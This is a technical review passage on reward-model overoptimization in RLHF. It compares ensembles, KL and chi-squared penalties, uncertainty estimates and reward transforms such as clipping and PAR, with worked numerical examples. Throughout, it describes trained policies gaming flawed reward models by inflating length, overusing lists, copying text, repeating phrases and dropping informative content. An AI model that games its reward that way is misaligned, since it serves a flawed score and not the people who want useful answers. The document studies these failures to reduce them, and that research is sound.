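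They suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from the same pretrained model, and they suggested pretraining several models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with their pretrain ensembles. Their results partly support the diagnosis, because separate pretraining made ensembles more accurate. But it didn't make disagreement a better basis for a penalty, since the mean still did as well as or better than the conservative rules in most of their comparisons.

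A correlation of 0.36 is too weak for precise penalties, but it is evidence against the simplest noise account, in which disagreement carries no information. The experiment used existing summaries, though, rather than responses from an optimized policy, where disagreement might be more informative. It also could not detect errors that the ensemble shared with the reward model used as ground truth.

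### Exploits that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that their pretrain ensembles failed to prevent. They trained policies against an ensemble's mean score and against each of its members, and compared the outputs with the preference data. In dialogue, lists made up about 8% of responses in the preference data but about half of the policy's responses after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the reward measured only whether a news article supported its summary, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

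These exploits probably have different causes. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so every reward model could have learned both preferences from the labels. This fits the shared-error account, with optimization exaggerating a small bias. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels show no overall preference for them. The lists could instead come from an association learned in pretraining, because all five pretraining runs drew on the same text collection. Reward models from different model families might not share that association, but they could still learn to favor length from the same labels.

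Only three of the five members produced policies that used lists about half the time. The mean reward followed the majority, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test whether minimum aggregation would have prevented the exploit. Length increased for every member, which is stronger evidence that ensembling cannot help.

The reward models may be scoring the short news summaries correctly. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so all members of the ensemble could be right about its accuracy. But the reward leaves out how informative a summary is, much as the reward in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omits some attributes. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and it hardly mattered whether their members came from different pretraining runs.

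Sample responses from Coste and colleagues' experiments also show traces of exploitation. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with conservative ensembles gave much shorter answers. But when asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the policy trained with a variance penalty repeated four times that users can access data "quickly and easily."

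### Why the members can all extrapolate alike

Far from the training data, one might expect different reward models to give wildly different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from their training data. A simple example shows how this can defeat every aggregation rule. Suppose that five reward models have all learned to favor length, awarding 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each hundred words, and that the training responses were all under 200 words:

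| Length | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 words | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 5,000 words | 50.0 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| 10,000 words | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 0.0 |

The ensemble members disagree more as responses get longer, as the extrapolation account predicts. But their mean score rises at least as fast as the standard deviation, so the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation both reward extra length at every length. The variance grows with the square of the length, so a variance penalty eventually reverses the preference for longer responses, but only beyond 5,000 words. Minimum aggregation would discourage extra length only if at least one member had learned to score longer responses lower.

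In this example, the reward models all learned the same preference from familiar responses, where it may have been roughly correct, and then extended it too far. An ensemble's failure is therefore good evidence against the idea that each reward model extrapolates differently, but not against extrapolation in general.

### Measuring distance from the preference data

A penalty based on distance from the training data could catch such responses even when every reward model likes them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model:

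uncertainty = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

Here e is the vector from which the reward model computes its score, b is a constant, and M summarizes the vectors of all the responses in the preference data. The formula resembles Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic penalty. It also resembles the distance in Miao and colleagues' detector, but it is measured from the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy's responses.

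To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, sampled its responses every ten steps, and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both dialogue and summarization, the formula's uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, and on summarization it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models didn't fix this.

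This is some of the more direct evidence for the extrapolation account because it connects the size of the error to distance from the preference data. But uncertainty and error both tend to grow during training, so the relationship between them could be weaker among responses from the same stage of training.

The formula can also assign low uncertainty to a response because its features were common in training, even if the comparisons revealed little about those features' weights. This happens because M records which features appeared in the training responses, but not which features the comparisons tested. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, almost every training response had feature 1, but the comparisons revealed almost nothing about its weight. The formula would therefore assign low uncertainty to A and B, the two responses that the reward model was liable to overrate. Zhu and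 colleagues avoid this problem by using the differences between compared responses instead of the responses themselves.

Zhang and colleagues then used their estimate to train policies with a method called AdvPO. Among the scoring weights that are plausible given the data, AdvPO finds those that are least favorable to the policy's responses on average, compared with a set of acceptable reference responses. It then trains the policy to score well under those weights. The method penalizes shifts in the average response, so unusual responses that differ in opposite directions partly cancel out. This makes it less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

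GPT-4 and human labelers compared the resulting policies. On summaries, AdvPO's responses beat those from ordinary PPO 75% of the time and lost 18% of the time. Much of this advantage came from the reference responses, since AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also used them. On dialogue, where many reference responses were poor, AdvPO beat that version 35.5% of the time and lost 25% of the time.

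A simpler method used the same uncertainty estimate to penalize each response separately. It beat a variance-penalized ensemble on both tasks, winning 64% of the time and losing 26% on summaries. But the comparison matched total size, with one 7-billion-parameter reward model against three 3-billion-parameter models. The result could therefore reflect a better reward model as much as a better uncertainty estimate.

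AdvPO also beat an ensemble of five LoRA reward models on summaries, winning 84% of comparisons and losing 16%. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the pretrained network unchanged, which reduces the compute an ensemble needs but means its members share most of their weights. This sharing might explain the ensemble's poor result, although AdvPO's use of reference responses may also have contributed.

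*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a pessimistic penalty to best-of-n sampling. Its theoretical analysis assumes that the learned reward is exactly right for familiar features of a response and that the true reward doesn't depend on any others. Under these assumptions, penalizing unfamiliar features is clearly a good idea. But they exclude errors that a reward model learned from its labels, such as a preference for flattery that the labelers shared. A penalty based on distance from the training data wouldn't correct such an error if the flattering responses resembled that data.

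### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score each response as a single model does. WARM, a 2024 method, avoids the extra computation by averaging the weights of several reward models into one network. This works reliably only if the models start from the same pretrained network. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages the weights of policies in a similar way, has the same requirement and notes that attempts to align the neurons of dissimilar networks have had only moderate success. Weight averaging therefore cannot easily combine models from different pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

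In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) average weights within one reward model. They make eight copies of some of the network's internal layers and train them on human preferences. One copy processes every input, while a router sends each input to a few of the other seven. They then merge all eight copies into one with a weighted average, so the finished model is as fast as an ordinary one. Training takes about twice as long as for a single reward model, while a four-member ensemble takes four times as long.

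With 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, the versions that used four or six of the seven specialized copies at a time generally reached higher gold scores during PPO than WARM or four-member ensembles did. Their gold scores still declined after peaking. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 nano, then compared policies trained with the six-copy version against policies trained with each ensemble:

| Ensemble's aggregation rule | Merged model won | Tie | Merged model lost |
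|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The mean ensemble was the strongest alternative and narrowly beat the four-copy version. Fu and Xue largely followed Coste and colleagues' procedure but used human labels, so this result gives modest support to the idea that the advantage of conservative rules under PPO depended on artificial labels. The support is not stronger because the judge never compared the ensembles directly and most comparisons were ties. The gains over single reward models are harder to interpret because the single-model baseline ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

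Merging the weights of reward models can reduce errors that differ between them, but it can't remove errors they all share. When *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM with reward models that all preferred biased responses, optimization still made the bias more common.

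## Why KL penalties act like early stopping

An ensemble changes the reward that the policy optimizes. A KL penalty doesn't change the proxy's scores, but makes it costly for the policy to move away from the reference policy. Developers choose a strength, λ, and train the policy to maximize:

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

A strong enough KL penalty always limits overoptimization, because it limits optimization. Researchers can test whether it does anything more by comparing the *gold–KL frontier*, the gold reward a method reaches at each KL divergence, with and without the penalty. If the penalty raises the frontier, it has led the policy to better responses. Otherwise, developers could have got the same result by dropping the penalty and stopping training sooner.

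### The penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size under several penalty strengths. Under the stronger penalties, the KL divergence leveled off during training. But at a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, so they described the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping."

At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, but their responses were no better. A developer who compared a penalized and an unpenalized run by proxy reward would therefore prefer the penalized policy for no good reason. Because the penalty always widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues turned it off in all their other experiments.

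They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that researchers choose by hand. They had seen some evidence of this sensitivity, and they mostly used the default settings for PPO.

PPO limits each update with a built-in penalty on divergence from a recent version of the policy. This penalty also indirectly makes divergence from the reference policy grow much more slowly. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that this indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, for unknown reasons.

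### One curve for every penalty strength

Some mathematics shows why a penalty might leave the frontier unchanged. Suppose that training finds the best possible policy for the penalized objective. That policy, already used in Gans's example, is:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(proxy(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the penalized objective can be rewritten as:

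average proxy reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π, π_λ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π = π_λ, so no other policy does as well.

The same policy also has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same or lower KL divergence. Suppose π_λ has a divergence of 5 nats. If another policy had a higher proxy reward at 5 nats or fewer, its penalty would be no larger, so it would score higher than π_λ on the penalized objective. This is impossible because π_λ maximizes that objective.

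Changing λ therefore moves the policy along a single curve, which depends only on the reference policy and the proxy. The formula has no separate term for the proxy's errors, so if an excellent response and an exploit have the same proxy reward, it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

As the penalty strength λ shrinks, the average gold reward changes with respect to 1/λ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and gold reward among the current policy's responses. Gold reward peaks when this covariance reaches zero. In Gans's example, quality peaks at about 0.862, when λ is about 0.036. Correcting the reward model would raise quality above this peak. If the exploit's spurious component were 0.25 instead of 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.66 nats would have a quality of 0.897, compared with about 0.86 on the original curve.

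Under ideal conditions, early stopping produces the same policies as a KL penalty. Suppose each training update maximizes the proxy reward minus c times the KL divergence from the previous policy. The formula for π_λ then applies to each update, with the previous policy in place of the reference policy, so each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(proxy/c) and rescales. After k updates, the policy is the same as one trained to convergence with a KL penalty of strength λ = c/k. For example, ten updates with c = 1 give the same policy as λ = 0.1.

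### Where real training leaves the curve

Real training need not follow this curve, and some of Gao and colleagues' runs didn't. On the curve, the KL divergence determines both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Their penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized run at the same divergence, so the unpenalized run must have been below the curve.

A policy can fall below the curve by changing in ways that affect neither reward. A KL penalty discourages such changes, which could explain the higher proxy reward. But the derivation doesn't fully account for what Gao and colleagues measured, because the gold reward stayed the same. If less of the policy's divergence came from such changes, it should also have gained some gold reward while the two rewards were still rising together.

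The derivation also doesn't explain the apparent advantage of PPO's built-in penalty. That penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the derivation, but the two nearly agree for small updates, so ideal training would still follow the curve. The advantage, if real, probably comes from details the derivation leaves out, such as the learning rate or the noise in each update. This would fit the warning about hyperparameters.

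Testing the early-stopping claim also requires choosing carefully which policies to compare. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during each run. Eisenstein and colleagues objected that a policy partway through training may be underoptimized, meaning longer training could find one with the same divergence and a higher reward. They therefore trained a separate policy for each value of λ for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, and used only the final policies.

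This choice matters because the claim equates an unpenalized policy stopped partway with a penalized one. If the two policies are both still in the middle of training, their gold rewards might match only because neither has reached the best policy for its objective. Converged penalized policies show what a penalty can achieve, but testing the claim also requires an unpenalized run to stop early. A better test would compare the gold rewards of several converged penalized policies with those of unpenalized checkpoints at the same KL divergences.

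The final policies do show how the best penalty strength depends on the reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, their average scores from the larger T5-XXL reward model were:

| λ | Single model, 220 million | Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | Single model, 3 billion | Pretrain ensemble, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
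| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With a single 220-million-parameter reward model, the best KL penalty strength was 0.1, and weakening the penalty further made results much worse. With the 3-billion-parameter models, scores were still rising at the weakest penalty tested. Under the two strongest penalties, ensembles using mean aggregation had almost no advantage over single models, so a test with a strong penalty could easily miss a real difference between reward models.

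### The cost of relying on the penalty alone

In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and that penalty greatly reduced the final gold reward. The conservative ensembles needed only 0.01, with no notable loss of reward. The derivation suggests that the stronger penalty reduced the reward so much because it held back good changes along with bad ones.

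Among the KL coefficients tested, 0.01 gave the single model the highest final gold reward, even though its gold reward still declined during training with that coefficient. Penalties strong enough to prevent the decline resulted in a lower final gold reward.

The twentyfold difference between 0.2 and 0.01 is only a rough measure of how much the ensembles helped. A coefficient has meaning only relative to the spread of the rewards, since doubling both the scores and λ leaves the best policy unchanged. Combining scores conservatively can change their spread, though probably not by a factor of twenty. Comparing gold rewards at the same KL divergence avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues' penalty failed to do.

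The KL divergences in the two gold-model experiments are not directly comparable. Coste and colleagues estimated divergence as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, because the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative. The two estimates agree only when the policies are close. If the log ratios are normally distributed, a true divergence of about 16 nats comes out as 150 with their estimate, which is where most of their plots end.

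### A stopping rule that uses the size of the error

Early stopping can work better if developers know something about how wrong the proxy is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The paper represents a policy as a vector that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is also a vector, and the dot product of the two is the policy's expected reward.

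Optimization moves the policy in the direction of the proxy vector. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. But the set of possible policies has flat boundaries, since no action can have a negative frequency, for example. When the policy reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall even though the proxy's error stays the same throughout.

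The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward are at most θ apart, and that the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The direction of movement could then be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward. Once this sum exceeds 90°, the true reward might be falling. The proxy gain per unit of distance is the length of the proxy vector times cos φ, so training should stop when:

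proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its highest possible value. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if this rate shrinks steadily during training, the stopping rule selects the policy on the training path with the best worst-case true reward.

In tests on grid mazes, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, though this figure depends on the choice of environments and reward functions. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most of the others would still rise.

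If θ is set too low, the rule may give no protection. Nobody knows the right value for a language model's reward, although Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments. A KL penalty contains no estimate of θ. Developers can compensate by testing several values of λ against human judgments, but they could choose a stopping point the same way.

### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

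A different penalty could also favor a different set of responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty and propose adding the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = ½ × average over responses y from π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. It therefore penalizes a policy much more for making very rare responses common:

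| Change in one response's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 80% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 50 |

The second change is dangerous because the reference policy almost never produces the response, so even a huge error in the response's score would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the optimized policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + 2χ²). With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.13 for the first change and 1.0 for the second.

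Huang and colleagues apply this idea in χPO, which changes one line of DPO to penalize both KL and χ² divergence. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by as much as 22,000. The combined penalty limits that factor to roughly 11.

"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" proves that, with a suitable penalty strength, χPO comes close to matching any policy that the preference data cover well. For DPO, it gives an example in which every penalty strength either permits overoptimization or is far too cautious. The paper presents this as evidence that overoptimization comes partly from algorithms that use their data poorly, not only from a lack of data.

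The proof assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the preference data, which often isn't true. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, for example, a different model, with 52 billion parameters, wrote them. The best penalty strength also depends on quantities that developers don't know.

A chi-squared penalty can, in principle, move the gold–KL frontier. A KL penalty already gives the highest possible proxy reward at each divergence, but a chi-squared penalty can give up a little proxy reward for more gold reward. In Gans's example, at a divergence of 0.67 nats, a KL penalty produces exploits 8.3% of the time, and the average quality is 0.858. A chi-squared penalty used alone produces them 4.5% of the time, and the average quality is 0.878. The proxy reward is about 0.621 in both cases.

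The improvement depends on the exploit being rare under the reference policy. If the rare response had been the best one, the chi-squared penalty would have suppressed it too and lowered quality. The improvement also disappears under heavier optimization, when only good responses and exploits remain and the KL divergence determines the share of each. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers the final policy's quality, not its quality at a given divergence, so it doesn't establish that the frontier would move for a real reward model.

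### What a successful penalty reveals about the cause

We can learn very little about why reward models fail from the success of a KL penalty, because every proposed cause does less harm under lighter optimization. If reward models are inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, a policy that stays near the reference policy will usually produce fewer of them. If optimization selects for noise, weaker optimization selects for smaller errors. If all reward models share a mistaken preference, it does less damage when the policy has less freedom to exploit it.

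A KL penalty's failure could be more informative than its success, since very heavy-tailed errors would let a policy exploit the reward model with almost no increase in KL divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty doesn't deal with the shift away from the reward model's training data when that data came from some other model. Researchers could test whether this shift matters by comparing the usual penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, with one that keeps it close to the model that wrote the training responses. If those two models wrote equally good responses but the second penalty led to higher gold reward, that would be evidence that distance from the training data matters, because neither simple noise nor a bias shared by all labelers would give the second penalty an advantage.

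## What bounded and transformed rewards show about extreme scores

Developers can limit how much the policy gains from a very high score, instead of penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Bradley–Terry reward models normally have no maximum score. One overrated response can therefore score far above all the others. When capping such scores prevents overoptimization, we can conclude that extreme scores caused it only if the cap does nothing else. But most caps also weaken optimization or change which prompts the policy improves on.

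### Clipping, squashing and centering

The simplest cap is clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), maps every score to a value between 0 and 1. Its logarithm, the log-sigmoid, is nearly linear for low scores and levels off just below zero for high ones.

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid need a sensible zero point, but the zero of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Developers therefore *center* each score by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

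| Centered score | Clipped at 3 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid starting from a definition of a good response as one that would be preferred to the reference response. They want the policy to favor responses according to their probability of being good. The best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by exp(reward/λ), so the reward should be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the log-sigmoid of the centered score.

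Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw scores and λ = 1, optimization increases the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid of the centered score instead. The method is called Preference as Reward (PAR) because this sigmoid equals the reward model's estimated probability that the response beats the reference.

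### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 9, and their gold rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the average gold reward starts at 1. With raw scores and λ = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward produces the third response 99.9% of the time, and the average gold reward falls to about 0.002. With a sigmoid applied to the scores, it produces the three responses about 29%, 33% and 38% of the time, and the average gold reward is about 0.96.

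The sigmoid seems to have almost solved the problem, but it mainly weakened the optimization. The KL divergence is 1.09 nats with raw scores and only 0.006 with the sigmoid. Adjusting λ allows a fairer comparison:

| Reward | λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of third response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 33 | 0.006 | 39% | 0.93 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.006 | 38% | 0.96 |
| Raw | 4 | 0.39 | 76% | 0.37 |
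| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 0.39 | 73% | 0.49 |
| Raw | 1 | 1.09 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 1.10 | Over 99.9% | Below 0.001 |

At equal KL divergence, the sigmoid does somewhat better because it narrows the third response's lead over the second. But it keeps the same ranking, so strong enough optimization still ends at the third response. Gold reward here is 1 plus the second response's share minus the third's, so any transform that scores the third response above the second leaves gold reward below its starting value.

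Clipping the scores at 2, by contrast, ties the second and third responses. They then have equal shares, and gold reward stays at exactly 1 however strong the optimization is. Clipping removes the wrong ranking of these two responses, but it would also have removed a correct ranking if the third response had been the best.

Tied rewards can also stop learning. Some algorithms learn by comparing several responses to the same prompt, so they learn little when every response gets the same high reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found that adding plausible wrong answers for comparison recovered a learning signal more reliably than changing the reward statistics alone.

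### Ranking errors and score size

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so it depends only on how the responses rank, and a strictly increasing transform of one reward model's scores cannot change the result. Overoptimization under best-of-n must therefore come from ranking errors. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both observed it there, so ranking errors are enough to cause it. If such a transform helps in reinforcement learning, the benefit may come from changing the size of the scores.

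*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) supports the first half of this argument with a bound that depends only on ranking. The bound limits how far a policy's win rate according to the reward model can differ from its true win rate. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its limit is n times the rate at which the reward model misranks pairs. If that rate is 0.1%, the win rates differ by at most 1.6 percentage points for n = 16, but the bound guarantees nothing for n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward model's errors can make best-of-n choose the sampled response with the lowest true reward.

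A very large scoring error can still cause a ranking error. In the example, the third response ranks first because the reward model overrated it by nine points. The test shows how a score misleads the policy, but not why the reward model gave that score, so heavy-tailed noise could still be responsible.

The test also requires a single reward model, because transforming several scores before adding them can change the ranking of the totals. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, but the first response has the higher total after a log-sigmoid transformation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that adding the transformed scores improved best-of-n with up to 191 samples. They attribute the gain mainly to choosing responses that did well on both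 measures, since best-of-n stayed too close to the reference policy for much overoptimization.

### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

The same researchers provide the best evidence that a transform can help in reinforcement learning. They trained 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's preference data and optimized a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. For each reward, they trained policies to convergence over 20,000 steps under a range of KL penalties. They then compared win rates at equal KL divergence, with a larger T5-XXL reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model as judges.

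Policies trained with the log-sigmoid transformation had higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to both judges. They also relied less on two known exploits: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The transformed reward needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same divergence, so a stronger penalty cannot explain the higher win rates.

The gain may still come partly from the policy improving on different prompts. With raw scores, improving a response from −3 to 0 raises the reward as much as improving one from 3 to 6. With the log-sigmoid, the first improvement raises the reward by 2.36 and the second by only 0.05, so the policy concentrates on prompts where it does badly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found fewer very high and very low scores with the log-sigmoid than with raw scores at similar KL divergences.

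Their measure of success also favors this kind of improvement. A helpful response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for that prompt, so improving it further could not add another win. The transform used the same percentile, estimated with the smaller reward model, as its reference. Average gold reward at equal KL divergence would be a more neutral measure.

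Neither part of the transform worked by itself. Centering alone made no difference, as one would expect, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy. The log-sigmoid alone made results worse. The transform's benefit therefore depends on where the scores level off for each prompt, so an arbitrary ceiling might not work as well.

*InfAlign* (2024), which also compares transforms by plotting win rate against KL divergence, suggests another reason for caution. It studies policies whose responses later go through best-of-n or worst-of-n selection. For worst-of-n, a suitable transform emphasizes the lowest-scoring responses, because those determine the result. A transform can therefore improve a policy by fitting it to the way developers will use it, even if the reward model makes no errors.

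### Comparisons at a fixed penalty strength

Fu and colleagues compared more transforms, but they plotted their results against the number of training examples, not KL divergence. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, using the same KL coefficient for every transform. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared the resulting policies with the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0. After adjustment for length, the win rates were:

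| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Centered on the running mean and divided by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, centered on reference responses (PAR) | 70.8% |

PAR had the highest win rate, but min–max rescaling came close without squashing high scores. Dividing by the standard deviation failed completely, though it is also a linear transform. The two linear transforms differ mainly in how much they shrink the rewards. If scores were normally distributed, those of 33,000 responses, roughly the size of the training set, would span about eight standard deviations. Min–max rescaling would then make rewards about eight times smaller than dividing by the standard deviation, so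 the KL penalty would be about eight times larger relative to the reward.

Other results also point to the KL penalty. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient for raw scores from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. Fixed ceilings on the reward had a similar effect. The clipping method in the table may have failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean as the policy's scores increased.

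Bounding a reward can greatly strengthen the effect of the KL penalty. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If raw scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at λ = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 50 nats from the reference policy. Using quantiles at the same λ reduces the divergence to 1.3 nats.

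Quantiles preserve only the ranking of scores, so we can also use them to test whether score size matters. Matrenok and colleagues compared their quantile method with REBEL, which trains on differences between raw scores. Both produced less length bias than DPO and SimPO, which learn from preference pairs. If large scores were driving the bias, REBEL should have done worse than the quantile method. However, a policy that learns from preexisting responses has fewer chances to discover new exploits than one trained with PPO.

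Fu and colleagues favor a different explanation. They argue that very large rewards destabilize PPO's *critic*, the network that predicts the reward a response will receive, which can lead to overly aggressive policy updates. They prove that bounding the reward limits the variance the critic faces, but with their training settings the limit is one million, too high to be informative. The critic's smaller and steadier errors during training are better evidence for their explanation.

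They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO, as the critic explanation predicts. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the rewards, so the difference could also arise because smaller rewards make the KL penalty relatively stronger under PPO but not under GRPO.

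GRPO can also undo the squashing. If a group consists of two responses with centered scores of 6 and 9, the sigmoid turns them into 0.998 and 0.9999, and GRPO then normalizes these to −1 and 1, the same values the raw scores would have produced. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem in image generation. Once the scores in a group were close together, GRPO exaggerated tiny differences, and image quality began to collapse around step 160 while the reward kept rising.

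PAR still reduced overoptimization in one GRPO experiment. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under raw scores as the proxy reward rose, but only to about 62% under PAR. This is modest evidence that the shape of the transform matters, since GRPO removes differences in overall scale. With Qwen3-4B, however, neither reward led to sustained overoptimization, and the final win rate was slightly higher under raw scores (84%) than under PAR (81%).

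In some PPO runs, PAR prevented a different kind of failure. With Gemma2-9B and raw scores, the proxy reward eventually collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that can no longer earn proxy reward isn't overoptimized in the usual sense, so preventing this collapse is weak evidence about errors in the reward model.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improved the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so developers didn't have to time early stopping as precisely. In a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate held up while min–max rescaling's declined, so the sigmoid may have had some advantage over linear rescaling. But a reward that levels off also puts less pressure on the policy to keep changing, and only a comparison at equal KL divergence could separate these effects.

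In *GEOALIGN*, an independent group (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) looked for high-scoring responses whose hidden states suggested a different direction of improvement from most others in the batch. They replaced these with other responses to the same prompts. This method outperformed PAR on dialogue and mathematics with Qwen3 models. It can reject a response that a strictly increasing transform would still rank highest, but its better overall results don't show that the rejected responses were exploits.

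### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A reward model's scores can become unreliable well before they look extreme. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's estimated probability that a response would beat the reference with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened once the estimate passed about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The sigmoid is still almost two thirds as steep there as at its steepest point, so PAR continues to reward higher scores in the range where they are less reliable.

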